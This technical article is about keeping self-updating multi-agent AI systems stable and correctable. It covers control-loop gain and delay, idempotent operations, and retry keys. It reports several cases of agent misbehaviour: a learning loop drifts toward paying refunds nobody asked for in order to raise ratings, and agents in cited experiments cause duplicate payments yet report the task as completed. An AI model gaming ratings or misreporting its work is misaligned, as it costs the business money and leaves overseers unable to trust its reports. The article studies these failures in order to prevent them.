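# Multi-agent systems that update themselves without human review: keeping their feedback loops stable, repeatable and correctable

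## What a self-updating agent system is and which loops it runs

A self-updating agent system is a group of AI agents that changes its own stored data, memory, instructions, tools, workflow or model weights without a person approving each change. An agent is a program built around a large language model that works through a task in steps. The model picks an action, such as looking up an order or sending an email. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then picks the next action. Several agents that divide work between them form a multi-agent system. Anthropic's product announcement *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes one such system, in which a lead agent breaks a job into pieces and passes each piece to a specialist with its own model, prompt and tools.

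Most agents run when a user sends a message, but a scheduled job starts at a set time without a request. Agents that seem to users to run continuously are started by timers and similar triggers. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes this pattern, in which an event starts an idle agent, and the agent does one stretch of work, saves information about what happened, and goes idle again. When a scheduled job measures something and then makes a change based on the measurement, one pass from measurement to change is a cycle.

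Cycles form a feedback loop if each change affects what the next cycle measures. The idea comes from control engineering, and *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents. A controller compares the output with a target and applies a correction equal to the difference multiplied by a number, the gain. With a gain of 0.5, it tries to remove half the measured error in each cycle. Negative feedback shrinks departures from the target, and positive feedback enlarges them. The loop is stable if the output returns towards the target after a disturbance, without growing swings. Stability depends on the gain and the delay, the number of cycles between a change and the measurement that shows its effect.

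### Analysis, correction and learning

A self-updating system can run three loops. In the analysis loop, an analyser reads the records of past work and lists what went wrong. In the correction loop, a corrector repairs the present state, for example by reopening a ticket or fixing a wrong database entry. In the learning loop, a learner changes the agents' future behaviour by editing what they will read or use on their next task. One program may run all three loops in a single run, but they should still be treated separately because a mistake spreads much further in some of them than in others.

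| What changes | Who writes it | What remains after the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Fault list | Analyser | The list, for as long as the corrector and learner use it |
| Stored data (orders, tickets, payments) | Corrector | The changed record, which mostly affects its own case |
| Memory (notes that agents read when they start a task) | Learner | An influence on every later task that loads the note |
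| Instructions (standing prompts, descriptions of tools) | Learner | An influence on every later task of that agent |
| Tools (code that agents call) | Learner | An influence on every later call, by every agent that shares the tool |
| Workflow (which agent does what, in what order) | Learner | An influence on every later task that takes that route |
| Model weights | Learner | An influence on all later output; nobody can delete one lesson from weights as easily as one note |

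So nearly everything outlasts the cycle, but in different ways. A wrong refund stays paid, usually with no further effect, while a wrong note keeps causing wrong refunds until something removes it. Whatever an agent learned within a session and never saved disappears. Anthropic draws the boundary of "memory" in the same place, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese press report. It uses the word for knowledge from experience that persists between sessions, which excludes the weights, anything learned inside one conversation, and the summaries a model writes to free up room in its input.

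Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports an experiment with the video game *Pokémon Red* that shows how long a bad note can do damage. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. Claude kept notes in a folder as it played. It recorded that a building was east of a mountain when it was actually west, so after leaving the building it played as if it had already crossed the mountain. It dropped off the same ledge three times and never reached the city beyond. The researchers then ran an offline pass that compared the notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the error and rewrote the entry. With the corrected note, Claude reached the city in a little under 2,000 steps. This is one demonstration, in a game where the correct answer can be determined from the log, whereas a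 help desk's log may not be enough to determine whether a customer deserved a refund.

Wang and colleagues take a related distinction from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A fast inner loop keeps a system within acceptable bounds, and a slow outer loop changes those bounds. Correction resembles the inner loop, and learning resembles the outer one. But Ashby's outer loop acts only when the inner loop has failed for some time, whereas a learner on a nightly schedule acts every night, even if nothing went wrong that day.

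### The update rule

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, put learning into one line:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the system's configuration for task i. It has four parts, which are the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. Instructions are not listed separately, so a builder who keeps them in their own files would benefit from adding a fifth part. The trajectory τᵢ is the record of the task, a sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, ...) that ends with the final state. The feedback rᵢ comes either from outside, such as a customer's rating, or from the system's own critique of its work. The function f is any procedure that turns the configuration, trajectory and feedback into the next configuration, θᵢ₊₁, and it may change one part or several. A system that updates nightly applies f to a whole day's trajectories and feedback at once.

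Shao and colleagues also say that the designer aims to choose f to maximize the sum of u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks, where the utility u is typically a measure of performance.

This is notation more than theory, since in practice f is often a language model reading logs, and nobody can write down what it will do. Each configuration is built from the previous one, so an error in θ₁ carries into θ₂ and θ₃ unless f happens to remove it. The utility depends only on the record and the feedback, so a harm that neither captures counts for zero. The notation correctly omits the corrector, because the corrector changes the world that the tasks come from and leaves θ alone.

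A self-updating system also has no human reviewer. When a person reviews changes, the output of f is only a proposal. The next configuration is f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ) if the reviewer accepts it and the old θᵢ if not. Without a reviewer, every proposal takes effect unless the builder replaces the reviewer with an automatic test, called an acceptance gate. Shao and colleagues then measured how self-updating affects agents' safety and found losses in all four parts of the configuration.

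### Systems already on offer

Anthropic sells a learning loop of this kind, called "dreaming", as a feature of Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service. It announced the feature on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026), which reported from the company's developer conference. Anthropic defines dreaming as a scheduled process that goes through past sessions and stored memory, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes, and uses them to reorganise the memory. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* adds that developers choose how often it runs and whether the changes apply automatically or wait for human review. There is little evidence so far that it helps. Anthropic cites a claim by Harvey, a customer that uses the agents for legal work, that completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests, but gives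 no baseline.

In November 2026 dreaming was still a research preview. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Dreams*, a dream takes one memory store and between 1 and 100 session transcripts as input. Over some minutes, or a few hours, it writes a second store with duplicates merged, stale or contradicted entries replaced with the latest value, and new observations added. It never alters the original. When the job finishes, the developer either attaches the new store to future sessions or discards it.

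Anthropic tells developers to review the new store before that last step, but the sample code goes straight from the finished dream to a new session that uses its output. With this interface, a few lines of the developer's own script can determine whether a system is reviewed or self-updating. Keeping the old store makes a bad update easy to reverse, provided that a person or an automated check detects the problem.

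OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, has a feature with the same name. According to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, it is off by default. Once the user turns it on, the software schedules its own sweeps of the workspaces of the main agent and any other configured agents. They run at 3 a.m. by default, according to Hongkiat's *OpenClaw's Dreaming Feature Helps Your AI Remember Better*. Each sweep removes duplicates, looks for recurring themes, then scores candidate memories and promotes some of them to a long-term file. The software saves the previous version of that file before rewriting it. OpenClaw lists four conditions for a rewrite: it may lose no more than a set fraction of the earlier entries, and it must give a source reference for every promoted item, stay within a size limit and have the expected structure. These conditions form a small acceptance gate, but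 none of them tests whether a promoted note is true, so a false note with a proper reference would pass.

AgentCore, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, stops one step earlier and leaves the customer to apply the changes. A language model uses records of real sessions to rewrite an agent's system prompt and tool descriptions, aiming to raise the score on an evaluator that the customer picks. AWS's *Recommendations* includes the warning "Review and test before applying them." According to AWS's *AgentCore optimization*, the service also stores configurations as fixed, numbered snapshots and offers controlled comparisons between versions. A customer who wrote a script to apply the rewrites without review would also have a self-updating system.

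### A help desk with three loops

An invented online shop has a help desk that handles about 600 tickets a day. A triage agent sorts the tickets, several reply agents answer them, and a refund agent pays customers back. They all read a shared memory with notes on how to handle common cases. The shop also runs an analyser, a corrector and a learner around these working agents, and no employee approves what they do.

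| Loop | Reads | Writes | Period | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket work | New tickets, shared memory, refund policy | Replies, refunds, ticket records | On arrival | The analyser, up to an hour later |
| Analysis | The last hour's tickets and refunds, refund policy | Fault list | Hourly, on the hour | Nobody |
| Correction | Fault list, current ticket and refund records | Reopened tickets, new replies, missing refunds | Hourly, at quarter past | The analyser, in its next cycle |
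| Learning | The day's tickets, fault lists, corrections and customer ratings | Shared memory, the agents' instructions | Nightly, at 2 a.m. | Nobody directly; the analyser meets only the effects |

Only the learner may write to the shared memory. Existing products allow this kind of restriction. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, for example, several agents can share one store with different access rights, some of them read-only. Because lessons can enter the memory only through the learner, a builder knows where to put a test. The analyser is the weak point in the table, because everything else depends on its fault list and nothing checks that list.

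Suppose that on Monday at 10.20 a reply agent refuses a customer a €40 refund that the policy grants. At 11.00 the analyser compares the ticket with the policy and records the error. At 11.15 the corrector issues the refund and writes to the customer, who then gives the shop five stars. So far the system has worked as it should. At 2 a.m. the learner reviews the day's tickets, finds that customers who received refunds left better ratings, and writes a note: "When a customer is unhappy, offer a refund early."

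On Tuesday the reply agents offer money to people who only wanted to know where their parcel was, and ratings go up. The following night the learner treats the higher ratings as evidence for the note and words it more strongly. This is positive feedback, and if it continues for weeks it becomes drift, a slow, cumulative departure from what the shop intended. Shao and colleagues illustrate the danger with almost the same case, in which a service agent links refunds with good feedback and starts to offer them unasked. The analyser will not stop the drift if it checks for refunds that the shop owed and failed to pay, but not for refunds that the shop paid and did not owe.

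### What goes when the reviewer goes

If the shop had a support manager who accepted or rejected each night's proposed notes the next morning, she would probably reject the refund note. An unattended system needs another source for whatever would enable her to do so.

The manager's judgement is independent of the system's. The working agents, the analyser and the learner may all run on the same language model. They would then be liable to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that any of them is right. The manager also knows things that no log contains, such as how thin the shop's margins are. A separate grader that does not see the first agent's reasoning restores some of this independence, but it lacks her knowledge of the business.

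She also slows the updates down. Nothing changes between 2 a.m. and when she reads the note, and she can hold back Wednesday's proposal until the effect of Tuesday's is clear. Without her, the system changes itself as fast as its schedule allows, even if the results of the previous change aren't in yet.

She may also notice something nobody told her to look for. No measure in the table tracks the total paid out in refunds, but a manager who saw that it had doubled would ask why. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities* (2026), AWS warns of agent failures that raise no error, look fine on dashboards and often surface only weeks later, through customer complaints. AWS is selling a remedy, so it has a reason to exaggerate, but the description mostly fits the refund note. The difference is that customers seldom complain about receiving unexpected money. A loss of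 quality that raises no error and does not appear in the system's own reports is called silent degradation.

Human review can also fail. A manager with 300 proposed changes to review will skim them, and after a month of harmless ones she may approve them all unread. The shop's system is then effectively updating itself without human review.

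## Setting how strongly and how often each loop corrects

Without a support manager to slow the updates down, the builder has to choose each loop's gain and how soon it acts again. A bad choice can make an error grow even if every correction goes in the right direction, as the simplest correction rule shows:

e(t + 1) = e(t) − g × e(t − d)

Here e(t) is the error in cycle t, g is the gain and d is the delay. The delay is 0 if each measurement already shows the full effect of the last change.

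Without delay, each cycle multiplies the error by 1 − g, where g is the gain. At a gain of 0.5, an error of 10 becomes 5 and then 2.5. At 1, the error disappears in one cycle. At 1.5, it becomes −5, then 2.5, then −1.25, so the loop overshoots but still settles. At 2, the error alternates between −10 and 10 forever, and above 2 it grows. The loop therefore settles at gains between 0 and 2, and overshoots only above 1. A gain below 0 produces positive feedback, as with the help desk's refund note.

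With a delay, the corrector goes on removing an error that it has already removed. Suppose the gain is 1, the delay is one cycle, and an error of 10 suddenly appears. The corrector misses it in the first cycle and removes it in the second. But the next measurement still shows the old 10, so it subtracts another 10. The errors run 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, and the pattern repeats for ever. At any higher gain the swings grow. For a delay of d cycles the loop settles only if

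0 < g < 2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

*Stability of a Delay Difference System* (Kipnis and Komissarova, 2006) credits this limit to *A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976), a paper in theoretical population biology. *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) gives the same limit as 2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1)). A builder who copies the formula should check how the paper counts the delay, because the count starts from one in Kipnis and Komissarova and from zero in this rule.

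Avoiding overshoot requires a much smaller gain. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) gives a bound of dᵈ/(d + 1)ᵈ⁺¹ for a delay of d cycles, which is a quarter when the delay is one cycle.

| Delay in cycles | Settles if the total gain is below | No overshoot up to | Three equal correctors settle if each is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
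| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 0.064 | 0.015 | 0.021 |

The last row applies to an hourly job that adjusts itself using customer ratings that take a day to arrive. With that delay, removing even a tenth of the error each hour would make the swings grow.

### Correctors that do not know of one another

Suppose the refund agent immediately pays claims below a threshold and asks for a photo of the damage for claims above it. The threshold is €60 but should be €50. Three hourly jobs, each added by a different developer, adjust it based on fraud, total payouts and complaints, respectively. Each job has a gain of 0.8, so each responds to the same €10 error by lowering the threshold by €8.

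In this example, three jobs adjust the same threshold every hour, each with a gain of 0.8, meaning it corrects 80% of the error it measures. The threshold starts at €60 and should be €50. Any one job alone would bring it to €52 and then to €50.40. Together they take off €24, which leaves it at €36. An hour later the threshold is €14 too low, so each job adds €11.20 and it rises to €69.60. Because the gains add up to 2.4, the error grows each cycle, from 10 to −14 to 19.6 to −27.4. A developer who read only one job's log would see sensible corrections in the right direction. With a gain of 0.3 each, the total is 0.9 and the error shrinks tenfold per cycle, which takes the threshold from €60 to €51 to €50.10.

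The trouble arises because all three jobs measure the error before the others' changes show up in it. If they ran one after another, and each measurement reflected the previous job's change, even a gain of 0.8 each would be harmless, because the error would fall from 10 to 2 to 0.4 to 0.08 within the hour. But complaints and fraud reports don't change within minutes of a correction, so running the jobs in turn would help little here.

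Delay also makes the safer setting slow to settle. With a delay of one cycle, three jobs at 0.3 each add up to 0.9, just under the stability limit of 1, and their swings take about 13 cycles to halve.

Itkin (2026) proves in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that two gains add if both corrections have the same delay. If the delays differ, the sum of the gains may not show whether the loop is stable. In one of his examples, with gains of 0.1 and 0.784, the loop settles when both corrections use errors one cycle old. It becomes unstable when the weak correction uses the present error and the strong one uses an error two cycles old, although the average delay is the same. A cautious builder can add all the gains and keep the total under the no-overshoot bound for the longest delay. The condition in *New Stability Conditions* then guarantees that the loop settles, even if the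 gains and delays vary from cycle to cycle, as long as the corrections don't fade away altogether.

### What each remedy costs

The most direct remedy is to let only one component set each quantity. In Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across many machines, an autoscaler adds and removes copies of a program to match the load. If the program's configuration file also sets the number of copies, reapplying the file overrides the autoscaler's changes. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* warns that the number may then jump back and forth, and recommends removing that setting from the file.

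A single owner can still take input from several jobs. When the autoscaler follows several measures, it calculates a number of copies for each and uses the largest, so the gains never add. The shop could likewise let its three jobs propose thresholds and have one job write the result. It would then need a rule for settling disagreements, and any rule favours some proposals over others. Taking the largest number of copies, for instance, errs towards paying for too many machines.

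Controllers that set different quantities can also interfere with each other if those quantities affect the same measurement. For example, one Kubernetes autoscaler changes the number of copies of a program, and another changes how much processor time and memory each copy gets. Microsoft advises against using both on the same processor and memory readings. Google Cloud's *Vertical Pod autoscaling* directs users to either use a combined autoscaler or base one of the two on other measurements.

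Smaller steps are easy to introduce, but they correct errors slowly. At a gain of 0.1 without delay, an error takes 22 cycles to shrink tenfold, which is about three weeks for a nightly learner. Smaller steps also make a stable loop settle further from its target when a steady influence pushes it away. If that influence raises the threshold by €1 per cycle, a corrector with a gain of 0.5 holds it €2 too high, and one with a gain of 0.1 holds it €10 too high.

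A job that waits until its last change is visible before acting again can use the gain limits for a loop with no delay. With a delay of two cycles, this means acting every third cycle. At a gain of 0.9, such a job shrinks a sudden error tenfold in three to five cycles, whereas a job that acts every cycle and avoids overshoot needs about eleven. The drawbacks are that new errors go uncorrected until the job next acts, and each large step depends on one measurement. The Kubernetes autoscaler applies a version of this to its data by setting aside processor readings from copies that are still starting up, because those readings don't yet show the effect of the extra copies. The shop's jobs could similarly ignore tickets that the agents handled before the last change to the threshold.

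The other common remedies limit the damage from noise and large swings but don't change gain or delay, so they work best on a loop that is already stable.

A dead band is a range of small errors that the corrector ignores. The Kubernetes autoscaler ignores differences of up to 10 percent by default. Kubernetes' *KEP-4951*, a design proposal, gives the example of 100 copies under 7 percent too much load. The formula gives 107, but the autoscaler keeps 100. Errors inside the band persist, and they can be larger in larger systems. A program that runs 1,000 copies may have nearly 100 too many. Kubernetes (2025) considers 10 percent suitable for most uses but too coarse for some, and has made it adjustable. A dead band also doesn't correct excessive gain. If the shop's three jobs, with a gain of 0.8 each, ignored errors below €5, an error of €4 would remain, while one of €6 would become −€8.40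 and keep growing in size.

Separate thresholds for starting and stopping a correction keep it from switching on and off repeatedly when a measure hovers around a single threshold. The shop might demand photos for all claims when more than 5 percent of refunds turn out to be unjustified, and stop only when the share falls below 3 percent. The drawback is that customers keep sending photos for some time after the problem has passed. The Kubernetes autoscaler treats increases and decreases differently in timing. By default, it adds copies immediately but removes them only down to the highest number it has recommended in the past five minutes. A builder who copies this should delay whichever change does less harm when it comes late.

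Rate limits cap the change per cycle. In one example from Kubernetes' documentation, the autoscaler can remove at most 10 percent of the copies or four copies per minute, whichever is more. To get from 80 copies to 10, it removes eight in each of the first two minutes. A cap also slows the response to a real emergency, and swings that would otherwise grow continue at a constant size instead. If the shop limited the combined change from its three jobs to €10 per hour, an initial error of €12 would lead to an endless alternation between about €4.50 too high and €5.50 too low. That is far better than runaway growth, but customers with identical claims would still get different treatment from one hour to the next.

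### Learning more slowly than correcting

Correction and learning often act on the same problem, so their gains can add too. The usual protection, called separation of time scales, is to run the learning loop so slowly that the correction loop has settled before each measurement. Gardener, a project for managing Kubernetes clusters, recommends this for the two autoscalers, with one adjusting the number of copies to short-term changes in load and the other adjusting each copy's resources to longer-term trends.

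An hourly corrector with a gain of 0.3 and no delay reduces an error to less than a tenth of its original size in seven cycles, so it would normally settle before the help desk's nightly learner runs. If the corrector's effects take a day to show, however, it won't settle between nightly runs, and the learner should run less often, perhaps weekly. Useful lessons would then arrive later, and a harmful one would stay in the agents' memory for a week before the learner had another chance to remove it.

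A slow learner can also miss a problem because the corrector has already fixed its effects. If every customer whom the reply agents wrongly refuse gets the money an hour later, the day's final records show no wrong refusals, so the learner has no evidence of a cause to fix. It should therefore learn from the faults the analyser recorded before correction.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) studies an AI agent that changes the controller of a physical system while it runs. Existing theory can guarantee stability if the agent adjusts parameters slowly enough, or if it switches between strategies rarely enough. But an agent that does both may destabilise a system that would stay stable under either change alone. A learner that rewrites notes and also changes which agent handles which ticket faces a similar risk, so it is safer to let it change only one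 of them at a time.

### Reacting to events or comparing states

A corrector can respond to each report of a fault, or it can repeatedly compare the actual state with the desired one. Kubernetes is built around the second approach, which its developers call reconciliation. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares it to a thermostat. The user specifies a desired state, such as three running copies of a program. A program called a controller then checks the actual state and makes or requests the changes needed to make it match.

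Events still trigger the controller, but according to Kubernetes' *Resources + Controllers Overview*, it then reads the current state of the system instead of relying on the event to work out what changed. Kubebuilder's *What is a Controller*, a guide for controller developers, describes two advantages. When 1,000 copies start at once, this kind of controller can record the result in one update, where an event-driven one might make 1,000. And if a user replaces a faulty version halfway through its release, the controller drops the old version immediately, while an event-driven one may finish installing it first. Event-driven code also has trouble with events its author didn't foresee, and Kubebuilder's *Good Practices* warns that this can leave parts of the system stuck until someone repairs them by hand.

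At the help desk, an event-driven corrector receives the message "refund of €40 missing" and pays €40. If the message gets lost, the customer gets nothing, and if it arrives twice, the customer gets €80. A reconciling corrector calculates the refund due on each ticket under the policy, subtracts what the shop has already paid, and pays the difference. A lost message then delays the refund by an hour at most, and a repeated one has no effect.

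Reconciliation requires the corrector to read many tickets that need no change, and someone has to write down the desired state precisely. The refund policy may be precise enough, but nobody can write down the ideal contents of the shared memory, so the method suits the corrector better than the learner. It doesn't guarantee stability either, since the autoscaler is a reconciling controller and still needs its dead band and five-minute wait. The Kubernetes documentation says that a cluster may never reach a stable state, and that this doesn't matter as long as the controllers are running and able to make useful changes. That is reasonable for interchangeable copies of a program, but a refund threshold that never settles is unfair to customers.

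The reconciling corrector also removes the whole difference in every cycle, so its gain is 1. If a payment takes more than an hour to appear in the records, the corrector finds the same €40 missing in the next cycle and pays it again.

### Where the model stops fitting agents

A language model has no fixed gain. If its instructions tell it to lower the threshold "a little", it may take off €2 one night and €15 the next. It can also fail to respond at all. In what Wang and colleagues call feedback blindness, a model gets a result from a tool but repeats its earlier plan anyway, so its gain at that moment is zero. For numerical settings, a builder can avoid much of this by letting the model judge what is wrong while ordinary code calculates the size of the change and enforces a maximum.

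Quality also has more than one measure. A correction that makes replies more accurate may make them slower, and a later correction for speed may undo some of the accuracy. Matsunaga calculated the upper limit on the gain for two quantities that affect each other like this. Suppose each correction acts at 87 percent of its nominal strength on its target quantity and at 50 percent on the other, and the two side effects have opposite signs. With a delay of one cycle, the limit falls from 1 to 0.68. A real help desk has more than two such quantities, and nobody knows these percentages for them.

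The measured error rate is also noisy. The help desk handles about 25 tickets an hour, so if its true error rate is 10 percent, the hourly figure will typically be off by 6 percentage points by chance. A corrector that responds to this noise creates real errors. Without delay, a gain of 1 produces errors about as large as the noise, and a gain of 0.3 produces errors less than half that size. A gain of 1.8 is still stable, but its errors are three times as large as the noise. Measuring over a whole day cuts the noise to about 1.2 points but adds delay. It is therefore best to stay well below the table's limits.

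Researchers have only begun to test whether real agents follow these limits. Itkin ran groups of agents from six language models on eight questions with numerical answers. Code outside the models calculated each correction from the known right answer, using a gain of 0.5. The prompt told the agents to follow this suggested correction along with their peers' estimates. With no delay, where the gain limit is 2, the estimates overshot the right answer in both directions in 0 to 4 percent of runs, depending on the model. With a delay of five rounds, the limit falls to about 0.28, and 58 to 100 percent of runs overshot. Because the experiment imposed the correction rule on the agents, it shows only that language models can pass on an unstable correction. Each run also lasted only 22 rounds, too few to establish whether the swings would grow, persist or die out.

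In a more natural test, Itkin let a language model check other agents' answers to 400 factual questions, again with either no delay or a five-round delay. The agents declined to answer so often that he could not tell whether the delay made their errors fluctuate more or less. He also openly reports problems in his earlier data, including code that miscounted the delay by one round.

Other recent work relies less on measurement. Wang and colleagues compare agents to control systems but don't test the comparison. Eslami and Yu derive conditions for stability and illustrate them with simulations. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, treats a model's mistakes as a disturbance from outside the loop, which lets engineers use standard proofs that a limited disturbance causes only a limited error. This assumption is doubtful for a self-updating system, because its mistakes come partly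 from notes that its own learner wrote. For now, builders can use the formula to rule out settings that would fail even with perfectly obedient agents, but they have to test whether the remaining settings work.

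## Making every scheduled operation safe to repeat

To stop the reconciling corrector's double payments, the shop needs a way to repeat a payment request without paying again. Lowering the gain wouldn't help, because the shop can't sensibly pay half of what it owes each hour.

An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, or f(f(x)) = f(x), where x is the current state and f(x) is the state after the operation. Suppose the analyser gives each reply a fault score between 0 and 1 and lists the replies that score above a threshold. "Raise the threshold by 10 percent" is not idempotent, because running the job three times multiplies the original threshold by 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331. "Set the threshold to 0.8" is idempotent, because the result is 0.8 however many times the job runs.

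Updates to memory should also be safe to repeat. If the learner appends the lesson "Check the tracking page before promising a delivery date" to a file, a second run leaves two copies, and every agent that loads the file reads both. Writing the lesson under a fixed name avoids this, because the second run replaces the first copy. The name should come from something stable, such as the ticket category, because a model that generates its own names may produce "delivery-dates" on one run and "parcel-promises" on the next.

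### Why scheduled jobs repeat themselves

Most schedulers rerun failed jobs, and a faulty scheduler may start the same job twice. A job that crashes halfway leaves behind some of its changes, which can interfere with the next attempt.

Agents often stop halfway through an operation without crashing. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies agents that act by writing short blocks of code. If the third line of a block fails, the first two may already have placed an order or saved an address. The agent sees the error, rewrites the block and runs it again. In 13,988 recorded runs on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, 1,897 blocks failed after making at least one such change. In 70.6 percent of these cases, the agent's new code made the same changes again.

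They then replayed a sample of 200 cases and compared the databases before and after. In cases where this comparison confirmed that a block was half-finished, they estimate that about a quarter of the recoveries did harm (plus or minus roughly 10 percentage points). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, and the harm remained at the end of every one of those runs. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping app, and only 9 of the 200 involved models from 2026, so the rate for current models could be quite different.

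### The lost acknowledgement

At 11.15 the corrector asks the payment provider to refund €40 and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, it may still be in a queue, or the provider may have paid and its reply got lost. The corrector can't tell which of these happened. If it gives up, the customer may get nothing, and if it tries again, the customer may get €80.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking the records before retrying can't always ensure that a customer is paid exactly once. Suppose the provider never executes the first request. A corrector that reliably gets the customer paid must at some point send a second one, say within an hour. Now suppose the provider does execute the first request, but after a delay longer than that hour plus the time a payment takes to appear in the records. Until it sends the second request, the corrector sees exactly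 what it would see in the first case, so it sends one here too. The provider eventually executes both requests, and the customer gets €80.

Checking works if the provider guarantees a maximum delay. The corrector can then wait that long, plus the time records take to update, and check once. Li notes that few providers document such a limit.

An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with a request so that the service executes the request at most once. Li's second proposition assumes that the service follows this rule and answers any repeat with the original result. The corrector sends the request with the same key until it gets an answer, so the service pays at least once. It doesn't pay twice, because even a copy still in a queue carries that key. For a batch of payments, the service must also resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

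### What agents do after a timeout

Li also built LIMBO, a test environment with six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. It can make a request fail in twelve ways, and it keeps a ledger of everything the services actually did. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. Some episodes ran in a minimal test program and others in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, which are production harnesses (programs that connect a model to its tools).

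The six strongest models rarely caused duplicates when checking could show whether a request had gone through. When the service had executed the request and only the answer was lost, they caused a duplicate in 0.5 percent of episodes. When the request was still on its way, they did so in 56 percent, because they checked, found nothing and tried again. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74 percent. The agent gets no error in that case, so only a key sent with the first attempt can prevent the duplicate.

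In the original setup, only the billing service and one social network accepted keys. Li then ran four of the models with keys available on every write that needed one.

| What happened to the request | Duplicates with few keys | Duplicates with keys available everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The service executed it, but the answer got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service executed it, but reported an error | 21% | 6% |
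| The service executed half of a batch | 25% | 0% |
| The service executed it after the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Overall, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. Li added this comparison after registering the study plan, so it is exploratory, but the effect is too large to put down to chance. The agents attached keys in 98 percent of episodes without being told to. In the late-request tests, they retried with the original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key, and from two that changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1".

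Waiting was a poor substitute for keys. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99 percent of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84 percent, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. With software that attached keys automatically, 94 percent of episodes gave the right result, and the average episode took a minute and a half.

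Many client libraries silently resend a request after a timeout. In Li's tests, imitating this default cut the share of episodes with exactly the right effects from 72 to 50 percent, so builders should turn it off for writes without a key. Each task in the tests ended with a sentence asking the agent to do everything exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates on the faults that checking could resolve rose from 29 to 51 percent for the weaker models and from 4 to 7 percent for the strongest. In 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. An analyser that relied on the refund agent's reports would therefore miss most double refunds, so it has to count the payments in the provider's ledger.

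All these services were simulated, and Li caused the faults deliberately, so the percentages apply after a fault has occurred. They don't show how often a real help desk would pay twice.

### Whether a retry was justified

A retry can succeed by luck. For example, blind retries will succeed every time if a builder tests a corrector against a provider that drops requests but never delays them. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore scores the decision to retry separately from its result. Under its rule, an agent may retry only if the original key still protects the request, or if there is proof, beyond a search that finds nothing, that the first attempt has ended without any effect and can't take effect later.

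Experimenters gave models four software tasks in which a request had timed out and a search had found nothing. The prompt included the original key and explained the service's rules. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the key in all 40 decisions. The experimenters then added a second, invalid key to the prompt. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the right key in only 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when they labelled it "Alternative key string". Other wordings produced a similar gap, with 27 of 120 decisions correct against 113 of 120. Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time in the original test, so the weakness may be specific to Luna. But logs and old tickets often contain keys from other requests, and a builder can avoid the problem by not letting the model choose the key.

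Testing single decisions can also make a model look safer than it is. In a version without keys, Sol declined to retry in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where an episode may include 40 tool calls, a model of the same name caused duplicates in 65 percent of the late-request episodes. The settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but an agent that declines to retry at one step can still resend the request several steps later.

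*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts the checks for completed operations in ordinary code around the agent. After an unclear response, the code waits briefly and checks whether the intended result exists. It retries only if the result is definitely missing, and if the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72 to 20 percent in one task and from 76 to 20 percent in another.

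This comparison exaggerates the method's benefit, because the prompt told the baseline agents to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Li tried a similar wrapper on models that were free to check for themselves. It made little difference for the three stronger models and lowered duplicates from 40 to 35 percent for the weakest. In a separate run, Mansoor and colleagues found fewer duplicates when the code checked and never retried (20 percent) than when it checked and then retried (28 percent). They never tested keys without checking, so we can't tell from their results how much the keys contributed.

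### Choosing the key

A key protects a request only if every attempt at the same operation carries the same key and different operations carry different keys. Many keys are hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from data. Any change to the data changes the hash completely.

| What the key is made from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A random number for each attempt | Every retry counts as a new request |
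| A hash of the message text | The key changes when the model rewords the message |
| The current time, rounded down to the hour | Attempts at 11.59 and 12.01 get different keys |
| A hash of all the request's details | The service may block a second, legitimate request with the same details |
| Order line and the policy rule that grants the refund | The shop may owe two refunds for one line under one rule |

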